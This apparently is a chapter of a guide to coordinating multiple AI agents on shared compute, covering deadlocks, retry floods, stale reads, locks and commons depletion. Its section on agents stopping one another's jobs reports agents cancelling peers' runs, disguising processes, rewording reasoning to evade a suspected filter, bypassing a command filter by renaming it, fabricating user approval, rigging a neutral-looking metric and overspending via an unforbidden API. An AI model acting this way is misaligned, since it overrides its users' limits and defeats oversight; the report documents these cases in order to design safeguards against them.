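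Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested a similar rule on Gemini by telling even-numbered agents to start on the right and odd-numbered ones on the left. The deadlock rate fell to 0% without extra model calls. Asking agents to vary when they start also brought the rate to 0%, but the group ate 0.28 meals per step instead of 0.73. Twenty runs without a deadlock are still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so a rule in the prompt is weaker than one a program enforces.

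Larger groups deadlocked less often, as the coin-toss calculation suggests. Gemini's deadlock rate was 10% with ten agents, and GPT-5.2's reached 95% with three agents in the February version.

A cluster scheduler usually avoids deadlock over GPUs by starting a job only when all the GPUs it needs are free. Deadlock can still happen when agents claim different resources separately. One agent may lock a dataset and then wait for a GPU, while another holds the GPU and waits for the dataset. Requiring every agent to lock datasets before claiming GPUs prevents this.

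### Floods of requests

An agent that doesn't know when a queue will have room may keep asking, which engineers call polling. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up background programs that polled 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,500 requests for each accepted job. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it is unclear how much work the flood of requests prevented.

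Repeated requests create another commons problem. Asking twice as often helps one agent get the next slot, but if every agent does it, the only result is twice as many requests to process.

Floods can also start by accident, when many requests fail at once and are then retried at the same time. Suppose 100 agents each need one model call, the rate cap allows 20 calls a minute, and every agent retries five seconds after a refusal. The agents will send 2,500 requests to get 100 accepted. If refused requests also count towards the cap, most of the agents may never get through. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *ContinuityBench*, found that 100 simultaneous conversations with a fixed retry interval locked themselves out of a backup provider in this way.

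**Growing waits and random delays.** The usual remedy is to wait longer after each failure and add a random amount. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, use this rule for retry number k, counting from zero:

wait = the smaller of a fixed maximum and b × 2ᵏ + a random time between 0 and b

If b is two seconds, the first wait lasts between two and four seconds and the fourth between 16 and 18. The random part adds at most two seconds, so 100 agents that failed at the same time would all retry within the same two seconds, at about 50 requests a second. Drawing the whole fourth wait at random between 0 and 16 seconds would reduce that to about six a second, though some agents would wait longer than they need to.

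**Admission limits.** A program between the agents and the provider can also limit how many requests are open at once. HiveMind halves its limit after an error and raises it by 0.5 when responses are quick, so a limit of eight drops to four, then rises to 4.5 and then 5. If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, it refuses all requests for ten seconds, then lets one through as a test.

Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind after three of 11 coding agents sharing one account failed from connection errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens. They say starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. In simulations with at least ten agents, 72% to 100% failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% with it. But the simulated agents stopped at their first unrecoverable error, so a harness that already retries would gain less. Limiting admission without retrying did not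 help in the test based on the original incident, where nine of 11 agents still failed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends capping retries as a share of all traffic, because a limit on attempts per request still permits a flood when many requests fail together. It also advises separate limits for resources that can run short independently, such as model tokens and repository access. Each user needs a limit too, or one busy user can fill the queue while total traffic looks normal.

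**Notifications.** An agent doesn't need to poll if the queue will wake it. HiveMind wakes only one waiting request when a slot opens, since waking them all would start another rush. A lost notification could leave an agent asleep forever, so it should still check occasionally, perhaps about every 15 minutes with slightly randomized timing. It also helps to give each job a single place in a shared queue, which repeated requests can't improve.

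### How long reasoning makes information stale

Agents can also fail by acting on old information. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives an example from programming. Agent A reads a file of helper functions and starts writing a program that calls one of them, `f_A`. While A is thinking, agent B tidies the helper file and renames the function `func_A`. A then saves a program that calls `f_A`, which no longer exists. Both agents did their own tasks correctly, but A relied on a stale read.

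Databases have always had this problem, but their operations usually finish in a fraction of a second. A language model may reason for minutes between reading a file and acting on it. If teammates change the file at random moments, at an average rate of r changes a minute, the chance that it changes during t minutes of reasoning is

1 − e^(−rt)

If a file changes every 20 minutes on average, a one-second operation has a 0.08% chance of using stale information, while five minutes of reasoning has a 22% chance. If four teammates each change the file that often, the five-minute chance rises to 63%. Faster models and smaller tasks reduce the risk by leaving less time for the file to change.

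A related failure is the lost update. Suppose two research agents each read an experiment log with 40 entries, add entry 41 and save the whole file. The second save erases the first agent's result, and neither agent sees an error. Messages can go stale too. If an agent announces a plan and a teammate corrects it, a third agent may start on the original plan before it reads the correction. The check that stops agents from acting with unread messages prevents this.

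*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed on a live cluster that giving agents separate files to edit is not enough. Agent A had to find and repair services running a faulty version of their software. Agent B had to create a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive some real traffic. A listed the faulty services before the canary existed, and B copied the service before A repaired it. The canary therefore kept the faulty version, although the agents never changed the same object. If they had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up without the faulty version.

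### What each protection costs

**Locks** let one agent reserve a file or device while the others wait. They prevent conflicting changes, but an agent that holds a lock while it reasons can block the others for minutes. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents at Cursor held locks too long, forgot to release them, or changed the shared file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. More prompting did not fix this, so a program should take and release locks for the agents, and hold them only while it saves a change.

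**Expiring claims** are locks that lapse unless the holder renews them. If an agent crashes while holding eight GPUs under a ten-minute claim, the group loses at most 1.3 GPU-hours. But if the claim is too short, a slow agent can lose it while still working, and a second agent can then claim the same task. The harness should renew the claim, because the model can't do so in the middle of a long stretch of reasoning. Each new claim can also carry a higher number than the last, so the storage system can reject late changes from a previous holder.

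**Version checks** let agents work without waiting for each other. If an agent reads a file at version 17 and later saves a change to it, the system accepts the change only if the file is still at version 17. This prevents lost updates, but the check has to cover what the agent read as well as what it changes. In the renamed-function example, no other agent changed the program that A was writing, so a check on that file alone would have passed.

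Version checks can make agents repeat work. If every rejection means redoing five minutes of reasoning, the expected total is 5 × e^(rt) minutes, which is 6.4 minutes at a 22% chance of conflict and 13.6 minutes at 63%. Version checks therefore suit resources that rarely change, and a busy file may need a queue instead.

**Isolated copies** let each agent work on its own version and merge it later. Yang and colleagues cite results for CAID, a coding system that scored 63.3% with isolated copies, 55.5% with a shared workspace and 57.2% with a single agent. Merging takes time, and the merged version needs its own tests. A group can't make a private copy of a live cluster and merge it back.

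At Cursor, giving each agent its own copy of the code moved some of the contention elsewhere. When hundreds of agents compiled their copies on one machine, the disk became a bottleneck. An agent that reviewed every merge became another bottleneck, so the developers removed it. The system then made as many as about 1,000 changes an hour, with a small but steady number of errors that Lin suggests fixing in a final pass before release. Accepting some errors for speed is reasonable for software that the team can keep repairing, but an error in a shared evaluation script could spoil days of experiments before anyone notices.

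Lyu and colleagues compared several protections on ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict. They also tested an alternative in which a program tells an agent when something the agent has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and, if it does, repairs only the affected part of its work.

| Arrangement | Canary example | Average speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s, correct | 1.00× | No parallel work |
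| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | About 1.5× | Only 13% of trials correct |
| Locks held to the end of the task | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Version checks with a full restart | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per trial and 1.83× the tokens |
| Notification and repair | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4× | 1.15× the tokens, and 5% of trials wrong |

In the canary example, agent B learned that the service had changed and replaced the canary's software with one command. Under the version check, agent B threw away about 32 seconds of work and started again.

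Notification is more complicated than the table suggests. The program must track what each agent has read and be able to undo changes that arrive in the wrong order. It also fixes an order of precedence among the agents at the start and sends notices only from earlier agents to later ones. Otherwise, two agents can keep responding to each other's changes forever. For example, if each tries to use half as many GPUs as the other, every adjustment by one prompts another by the other.

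The comparison also puts locks and version checks at a disadvantage, because the tasks were bound to conflict, agents kept their locks until they had finished everything, and a failed check restarted the entire task. A team whose agents rarely touch the same things would lose much less with either method.

### Fixed assignments and slow teammates

Assigning tasks in advance can also reduce conflicts. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* with teams of up to five agents, each team using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, some of which depended on others. In one experiment the researchers assigned the tasks, and in the other the agents chose their own while exchanging messages.

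| Median result | Tasks assigned in advance | Agents choose tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36× | 0.88× |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between the slowest agent and the average | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

The teams that chose their own tasks were typically slower than a single agent. Members edited the same file simultaneously, rewrote files a teammate had finished, and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready. They also spent more rounds talking without completing anything. The number of messages grew with team size, as expected when any member can message any other. Five agents form 10 pairs and ten agents form 45, whereas a lead needs only one channel to each member.

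Even perfect coordination can't speed up work that has to happen in sequence. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, n agents can be at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

times as fast as one. For five agents, that is 3.6 times when 90% of the work can run in parallel but only 1.2 times when 20% can. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and most of the teams stayed well below it.

The gap between the slowest agent and the average was about half as large in the self-organizing teams, where agents could pick up other unfinished tasks instead of waiting for a slow teammate. Part of that difference may come from rounds in which agents only exchanged messages. These teams were still slower overall, so the gain did not make up for the conflicts.

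The comparison somewhat favours fixed assignments, because the researchers divided the tasks before timing began. A real team lead would need time and tokens to do that, and could get it wrong. Lin also found fixed plans too rigid at Cursor, where a system that waited for every worker before planning again was only as fast as the slowest one.

A team can combine the two approaches by giving every task one owner at the start and letting another agent claim it if the owner's claim expires. Near the end of a project, the team can also run a second copy of a late task and keep the result from whichever copy finishes first, as large data-processing systems do. The second copy uses extra compute, so it makes sense only when other work is waiting for the result.

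### Finding the cause

Logs of who requested, held and changed each resource are usually enough to tell these failures apart.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent holds something and no job starts | Deadlock | Grant everything a job needs at once, or number the resources and claim them in order |
| Resources are free but every agent waits | Each agent expects another to go first | Have a program assign the next turn |
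| The queue gets many requests and accepts few jobs | Polling | One place in line per job, and a notification when it starts |
| Errors return in regular waves | Identical retry intervals | Growing random waits, with a cap on total retries |
| Work passes its own tests but fails after merging | Stale read | Check the versions of everything the agent relied on, and test the merged result |
| A log entry or edit disappears | Lost update | Reject a save if the file has changed since the agent read it |
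| A file or GPU stays reserved after its agent has stopped | Forgotten lock | A claim that expires unless the harness renews it |
| Agents keep redoing rejected work | Too many conflicts for version checks | Smaller tasks, or a queue for the busiest file |
| The whole team waits for one member | A slow agent with a fixed assignment | Let another agent claim the task after a deadline |

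## Preventing agents from stopping one another's jobs

Agents sometimes stop one another's jobs on purpose. In June 2026 Tanishq Mathew Abraham, an AI researcher, reported that one of three research agents running on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had cancelled the other two agents' runs because they were "stealing" GPUs. He gave this account in a single post, without logs, and did not say what the agent had been told or how much GPU time was lost.

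### What probably happened

The agent most likely stopped the jobs because it didn't know the other two agents were authorised. An agent that needs busy GPUs can list the running jobs, but the list may not show that the person who started it also started two other agents an hour earlier. An agent told to finish its experiment could easily mistake their jobs for leftover or unauthorised ones.

Ordinary permissions may not have stopped one agent from cancelling another's jobs. Slurm normally lets a user cancel only that user's own jobs, and Linux applies a similar rule to running programs. Both check the account, not the agent using it. If one person launches three agents from one account, each agent can cancel everything the other two have started. An agent that looks up a job's owner before cancelling it will find its own user's name, which it could mistake for permission.

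This is an inference, and the agent may have understood the situation and gone ahead anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. In some of those cases, measurements of its internal activity indicate that it is aware of overstepping. Telling the two explanations apart would require the agent's instructions, what it read before cancelling, and the reasons it wrote down at the time.

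### A better-documented case

The same system card describes a similar incident that Anthropic found in its own records. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems independently, but a faulty setup sometimes started several of them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and rate limits. Many agents killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own, for example by disguising them. Some wrongly believed that a filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down, so they changed its wording.

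Anthropic calls such behaviour very rare and observed only this one instance. That is weak evidence about the risk to a team on a crowded machine, because most of the traffic Anthropic monitored presumably came from agents that were not competing for resources. The incident also resembles the Codex case more than most experiments do, because the agents' tasks were compatible and the conflict arose only from their environment.

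Both cases are anecdotes. The closest controlled evidence comes from the overnight budget simulation, in which some models took over other users' jobs several times a night and Opus 5 never did.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In August 2026, Anthropic studied open conflict between agents in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model, each with its own virtual machine, had to rewrite the same Python program on a fourth machine, each in a different language. Only one version could end up running there, and no agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and watched the agents for four hours in each.

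Every model soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing it. The agents interfered with one another's programs and accounts, automated the interference, and disguised some of it as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. The last column of the table adds what each ending would mean if the agents were fighting over GPUs.

| Ending | What happened | Equivalent on a cluster |
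|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One job runs because its agent acted first |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part | One job runs because the others gave up |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to stop | The jobs run in an agreed order, or some withdraw |
| Not settled | The conflict lasted until the end | Agents keep killing and restarting jobs |

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never resolved. With Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, most conflicts ended within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to step in.

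In some episodes with both Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and negotiating a truce. The 98% therefore describes how the episodes ended, not how the agents behaved earlier. This matters on a cluster because restoring access doesn't recover the hours lost when an agent kills another's run.

The agents' agreements could also be bad for their users. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a speed contest between the three versions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and noted that it should not appear to be picking a metric to suit itself. The losing agents then dropped the tasks their users had given them. On a shared cluster, an agent might similarly give away its user's GPUs for the night, and the user might not find out until morning.

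### A dispute over a task and a dispute over GPUs

The experiment was not about scarce compute. A conflict over GPUs should be easier to settle than one over which language to write a program in, where only one agent can get its way. Two agents can split eight GPUs or take turns using them, and waiting is nearly always possible. Waiting doesn't waste GPU time if the other agent's job is doing useful work.

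The agents also had far more power than most cluster users. In one episode, Mythos Preview observed that it had root access, meaning full control of the machine, and could use it to take away the other agents' rights, which an ordinary Slurm account can't do. All three agents were also copies of one model, so they were likely to use the same tactics.

However, the experiment reproduces the ignorance that probably mattered in the Codex case. In the experiment, an agent kept finding that its work had been undone, had no explanation, and assumed the worst. An agent whose job keeps losing its GPUs could just as easily do the same. Anthropic did not report a version in which the agents knew about one another from the start or lacked root access, so the experiment can't show how much either change would help.

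### Why capability did not guarantee restraint

Mythos 5 produced the most peaceful endings in the experiment, but it was also the model in the mathematics incident, and its system card reports somewhat more reckless and destructive actions than for Opus 4.8. One possible reason for the difference is that agents can agree to a truce only if they recognise that they are dealing with other agents. The agents in the experiment could work out that someone else had been given a different language, while those in the mathematics incident that blamed a filter did not know there was anyone to negotiate with.

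Anthropic suggests that to settle a conflict, an agent needs to consider how others see the situation and will react, and to judge when to stop and defer to a human. It attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider the others' goals. Skill at carrying out a plan is a separate ability, which can help an agent write a fair proposal but can also help it lock everyone else out before they can respond.

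Training can make agents more or less likely to come into conflict. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects that as developers train models harder to complete tasks, overeagerness may turn increasingly subtle mistakes into conflict, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate. The faulty mathematics setup fits that description. Anderson also reports that Claude models trained partly to resist hostile agents began lying to rivals and threatening them in a simulated business. The behaviour disappeared from Opus 4.8 when Anthropic left out that training and some business-specific training. Models that can't be talked out of their tasks may also refuse to wait their turn for compute.

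An agent that yields too readily is no better than one that stops other agents' jobs, because it would give up its user's GPUs to any teammate that asked. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to one another during an unauthorised attack on another company.

### What each safeguard prevents

How a model treats other agents' jobs can change with its next version, so a group shouldn't rely on the model's behavior alone. Most of the available safeguards are ordinary practice on clusters. None of the experiments covered here compares the rate of cancelled jobs with and without one of these safeguards.

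| Safeguard | What it prevents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account for each agent | One agent using another's permissions | Ordinary practice |
| Cancellation limited to the owner | Direct cancellation of a teammate's job | Ordinary practice |
| Reserved capacity | One agent being left with no GPUs at all | Ordinary practice |
| A list of active agents and their purposes | Mistaking an authorised job for an intruder | Partly tested: takeovers occurred even though agents could see who owned each job |
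| Attributed actions | Disguise, and blaming the wrong cause | Partly tested: takeovers occurred even though a log named the agent responsible |
| An instruction to stop and ask | Acting on a guess | Similar written rules tested, and agents often broke them |

Agents that share an account can cancel one another's jobs even if only a job's owner may cancel it, so each agent needs its own account. Separate accounts do little, however, if every account may cancel every job. The accounts should not have administrator rights, because an agent with those rights could change the permissions. Placing all of one person's accounts in a single Slurm group keeps the extra accounts from increasing that person's fair share.

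If a person can't create extra accounts, a small program can hold the cluster login, submit jobs for the agents, and cancel a job only when the agent that submitted it makes the request. The agents must have no other access to that login. A filter that only blocks the text of a cancel command is weaker. The system card describes Mythos 5 getting past such a filter by calling the blocked command under another name.

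Separate logins also matter outside the cluster. Office Claws' practical guide *How to Run Multiple Codex Agents at Once Without Tripping Over Yourself* (2026) warns that one of four agents sharing a subscription can use up the subscription's message allowance and halt the other three. Their work stops even though no agent has cancelled it. A second login helps only if it has its own allowance.

A group that runs code from strangers has to separate the jobs more strictly. Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* describes a prize competition that ran agents' code on shared GPUs. The organisers assumed the code was hostile, and the system was designed to isolate each contest's code from the internet, other contests, and the account that held the submissions and results.

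**Reserved capacity.** An agent that always has some GPUs of its own has less reason to try to take another agent's. Lambda's reserve was instead meant to keep a round from running too long and delaying the next one. The organisers started with one GPU and kept three more to launch as demand grew. Either kind of reserve wastes capacity when it sits idle.

Suppose each of three agents has two reserved GPUs and leaves them idle 30% of the time. The group loses

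3 × 2 × 24 × 0.3 = 43.2 GPU-hours a day

Suppose an agent cancels two four-GPU runs after 12 hours, as might have happened in the Codex case. If the runs saved no progress, the group loses 96 GPU-hours, and the reserve would save as much compute as it leaves idle by preventing one such incident about every two days. If the runs save their progress every hour, each loses half an hour on average, and the group loses only 4 GPU-hours. The reserve would then have to prevent about 11 incidents a day. Saving progress is the better first step, and it also protects against crashes. A reserve makes more sense if the cluster uses preemption, because other jobs can then borrow the idle GPUs.

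Agents should be able to see a list of each agent's task, the person responsible, its job numbers, the GPUs it is using and when it should finish. The harness can fill in most of this from the scheduler's records, so the list doesn't depend on agents remembering to update it. The best time to show this information is when an agent tries to cancel a job. The refusal message could identify the job as a teammate's and include who authorised it, what it is for and when it should end.

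Agents can't tell from a list of jobs whether one has hung. An agent that sees no progress for an hour may conclude that a teammate's job has hung when it is only loading data. If each job is given a time limit when it starts, the scheduler can decide when to stop it, and the owner can ask for more time.

**Attributed actions.** When someone cancels a job, the agent running it should receive a notice with the name of the account that cancelled it and the stated reason. This would have given the agents in the mathematics incident less cause to suspect a filter. The scheduler has to add the name itself, since agents in Anthropic's experiment sometimes made their interference look like another agent's. Attribution doesn't prevent the first cancellation, but it helps the group identify which agent to pause.

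**Stopping to ask.** Prohibitions cover only what their author thought of. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes telling Codex sessions to keep working until their batch was complete. The user forbade the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the pay-per-use API. When one session reached the subscription's limit, it wrote a program to call that API and spent $453 in a day. The user had expected it to stop and ask, because Claude Code had always asked before spending money. This is one person's account, and it concerns money instead of other agents' jobs, but here too an agent ran short of a resource and did something that nobody had explicitly forbidden.

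A broader instruction specifies which jobs the agent may change: "Change only jobs you started. If another job is in your way, leave it running, report it, and wait or do other work." It should also specify whom to ask and what to do if no answer comes before morning. Otherwise, an agent told both to ask and to finish by nine has to decide which instruction matters more.

Agents can act on approval that no human gave. Anthropic's system card records a case in which Mythos 5 made up a user message approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. In another, a helper agent treated its supervising agent's instruction as approval to edit a running job, although a human had told both of them to leave it alone. Before letting an agent cancel a teammate's job, the scheduler should therefore check for approval in a channel that agents can't write to.

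A group can test its arrangement by filling the GPUs with dummy jobs from a second agent's account, giving the first agent an urgent experiment, and recording whether the first agent waits, asks or tries to cancel the jobs. Repeating the trial without the list or the instruction shows whether either makes a difference. Attempts to cancel count even if the scheduler blocks them, because they show what the agent would do on a machine with looser permissions. A few trials without an attempt can't rule out occasional ones, so the ownership check is still needed.

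## Limiting use when present demand reduces later supply

Agents can leave one another short even if they never interfere with one another's jobs, because some supplies shrink when a team uses them too heavily. Using less now helps only if the unused supply is still available later, and much compute can't be saved for later use.

### When conserving compute is worthwhile

A team can save part of a fixed token grant until the grant expires, but it can't save unused hours on a GPU that its group owns. Saving tokens makes sense if early results will show which experiments are worth running, and if the rate cap lets the team use the saved tokens before they expire.

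An agent can save unspent credits only up to a limit. Suppose it starts with none, receives 10 a day and can hold at most 50. It can save for a job that costs 40, but after five days without spending, it loses any further credits until it spends some.

Some shared services slow down for everyone when too many agents use them heavily. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of a model provider's interface shared by many users' assistants. Suppose such a service can answer 20 requests a minute, but only 12 when it receives 30 or more, because it spends time rejecting the rest. Four agents that each send eight requests a minute get three answers each, but they would get five each if they sent only five.

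Some shared resources regrow from whatever is left, as a fish stock does. The closest equivalent in computing may be a service whose income pays for its GPUs. If research agents take so many of those GPUs that customers leave, the service can buy fewer the next month.

A group can compare each period's supply with the previous period's use to tell whether using compute now reduces what is available later. If heavy use never lowers the next period's supply, and unused supply doesn't carry over, using less now won't leave more for later.

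### How a regrowing pool runs down

The standard model of regrowth is the logistic rule:

regrowth = r × S × (1 − S / K)

Here S is the amount in the pool, K is its capacity and r is the growth rate. Regrowth peaks at rK/4, when the pool is half full, because a small pool has little to grow from and a nearly full one has little room left. With a capacity of 100 and r = 0.4, the peak is 10 units per round.

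Suppose four agents start with 50 units in the pool, and each takes 3 a round after the pool regrows.

| Round | Pool at start | Regrowth | Taken | Pool at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 39.5 |
| 10 | 28.0 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 24.1 |
| 13 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 0 |

At first the agents take only 2 units more than the pool regrows, and after five rounds it still holds almost 80% of what it started with. But a smaller pool regrows less, so the decline speeds up. If each agent had taken 2.5 units, the pool would have stayed at 50, and by round 17 the agents would have received more in total than they got by draining it.

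The longer the agents wait, the more they have to cut back. If they cut back to 2.5 each after round 10, the pool keeps shrinking, because it now regrows by only 7.3. They would have to drop to about 1 each for six rounds to bring it back to 50. Saving too much is also wasteful, because a full pool doesn't regrow and the agents could draw it down to 50 without reducing later supply.

Whether agents gain from restraint depends on how much they value later rounds. Suppose the game never ends and a unit received next round is worth γ times a unit received now. The four agents together do better by taking a total of 10 a round if γ is above about 0.88. If three agents keep taking 3 each, the fourth has to drop to 1 to hold the pool at 50. It gains from this only if γ is above about 0.97. Between those values, all four would gain from a joint limit, but none would gain from saving the pool alone.

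### GovSim and the models that came after it

The best-known test of language models on such a pool is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if they take 60 a month, they empty the lake in the third month. Mistakes therefore do much more damage than in the logistic example.

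Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now old. The best, GPT-4o, sustained its pool for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the others never did. Removing the discussion increased overuse by about 22% among the four strongest models.

Much of the failure came from a lack of skill. In a separate test without a group, even the best model chose sustainable catches at most 30% of the time, and models that chose them more often also kept the pool alive longer in the group. Reminding the agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount extended survival by an average of four months. The reminder also gave them the calculated limit, so it may have helped their arithmetic as much as their moral reasoning.

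Later models still vary widely. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight of them in a version of the fishing game where each of the five agents needs seven units a round to survive. The lake could sustain a catch of 50 and the agents needed 35 in total, but all five lasted 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five of its runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Mistral Large 3 failed by catching too little instead of too much. Its groups never took more than the lake could replace, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived.

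In a harder version, the lake's capacity fell to 65 during the game, so the agents had to save some of the early surplus to cover the later shortage. Only 5% of runs ended with every agent still in the game.

How agents reason can matter more than which model they run on. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the discussion from GovSim and ran 150 games for each way of prompting Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Ordinary agents kept the pool going for an average of 26.5% of the 12 rounds. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do raised this only to 32.2%, since an agent that expects the others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first. When the researchers told each agent to work out from the shared description whether the task required dividing something, and to take its own part, the pool lasted for 85.2% of the rounds. Similar reasoning often leads copies of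 one model to make conflicting choices, but here it helped them settle on the same division without exchanging messages.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents with equal power shared a pool that held up to $120 and doubled each round. GPT-5, o3 and three other models sustained the pool in every run, while o4-mini did so in 40% of runs. This result is more encouraging but harder to interpret, because the agents also earned points from whatever stayed in the pool. Taking another $3 earned an agent 1 point but reduced its share of the remainder by 0.75 points, for a net gain of only 0.25 points.

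### Draining the reserve when demand exceeds regrowth

GovSim shows that groups often deplete the shared pool, but not how much pressure causes this. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varied that pressure. Four copies of a model each managed a site that produced electricity by day and used it at night. After using its own stored surplus, each site was short by 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night, or 11 for the group. To cover the shortfall, each model could draw on a shared reserve that regrew by the logistic rule, switch off some flexible use, or buy from the grid.

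The agents were instructed to keep their own sites running. The prompt warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity, but did not ask the agents to preserve it. They could see the reserve's level and expected inflow, but could not message one another and did not know that the run would end after 24 rounds. The main conditions differed only in growth rate.

The table shows how far the reserve fell, on average, below the level at which it regrows fastest. Rounds at or above that level count as zero. A value of 0.394 means an average shortfall of 39.4% of that level. Each figure is the mean of ten runs.

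| Peak regrowth, with demand at 11 | 13.75 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve when it could replenish as much as they needed and ran it down when it couldn't. In the scarcest condition, they nearly emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20. At least 93% of the electricity they had to buy from the grid was bought in the second half of the run, so they mostly reduced their own later supply.

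They could have avoided this by using slightly less power. In the scarcest condition, demand exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kilowatt-hours a night, or about 0.46 per site. Each site used 10 a night, so switching off about 5% of its load would have closed the gap. Covering the full shortage would have taken 1.2 times peak regrowth. In the first 12 rounds, the GPT and Grok agents requested 1.04 and 1.11 times peak regrowth, respectively, so they seem to have held back a little. The Gemini agents requested 1.48 times.

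### Why the agents look impatient

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these runs with two calculations that used the same rules for the reserve. In the planner calculation, a single decision-maker chooses the policy for all four sites that is best for the group. In the open-access calculation, each site chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both count a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and one switched off as a loss of 0.5, and both discount later losses by a factor of γ per round.

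With γ = 0.95, a loss ten rounds away counts about 60% as much as one today. Both the planner and open-access calculations then preserve the reserve, so self-interest alone doesn't explain why the agents drained it. With γ = 0.90, the same loss counts 35% as much. The planner still preserves the reserve in the scarcest condition, but open access produces a shortfall of 0.582, almost the same as Grok's 0.576. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore say that the agents behave like "impatient optimisers".

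This describes only the outcome, and the agents may not have weighed the future at all. An agent would also look impatient if it was just covering tonight's shortage, misunderstood regrowth, or expected the others to drain the reserve anyway. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The simplified calculations also assume that each policy stays the same in every round and that the rounds never end.

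More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shortfall. With higher reasoning effort, Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest condition dropped from 0.455 to 0.102, but GPT's and Grok's did not clearly change. The study tested no other remedy.

### What happens in larger groups

An agent in a large group has less reason to hold back, because its restraint saves a smaller part of the pool. Willis and colleagues tested this with strategies written in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote descriptions of strategies, either selfish or meant to benefit the group, and then turned them into programs. The researchers collected 9,216 such programs for three games, so they could run groups of up to 256 agents without calling a model every round.

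In their common-pool game, if all players are restrained, they take half the pool in total and it grows back fully. A greedy player takes twice as much as a restrained one, whatever the group size. One greedy player leaves the next round's pool about 16% smaller in a group of four, but only 0.8% smaller in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a higher earner. When the users played in groups of four, their total earnings ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of 64, the figure was 15%, and 81% of the users had chosen the selfish attitude.

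Copying caused much of the fall. Large groups running on Claude's or GPT's strategies still did well when there was no copying and no selfish members, although Gemini's reached only about 50% in groups of 64. The players had just two options each round, could not talk, and saw only how many others had held back. The fall might be smaller on a cluster where users can see who is taking what. Even so, the result is a reason not to rank agents by how much each one gets done, because users will copy whichever setup takes the most.

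### Comparing the remedies

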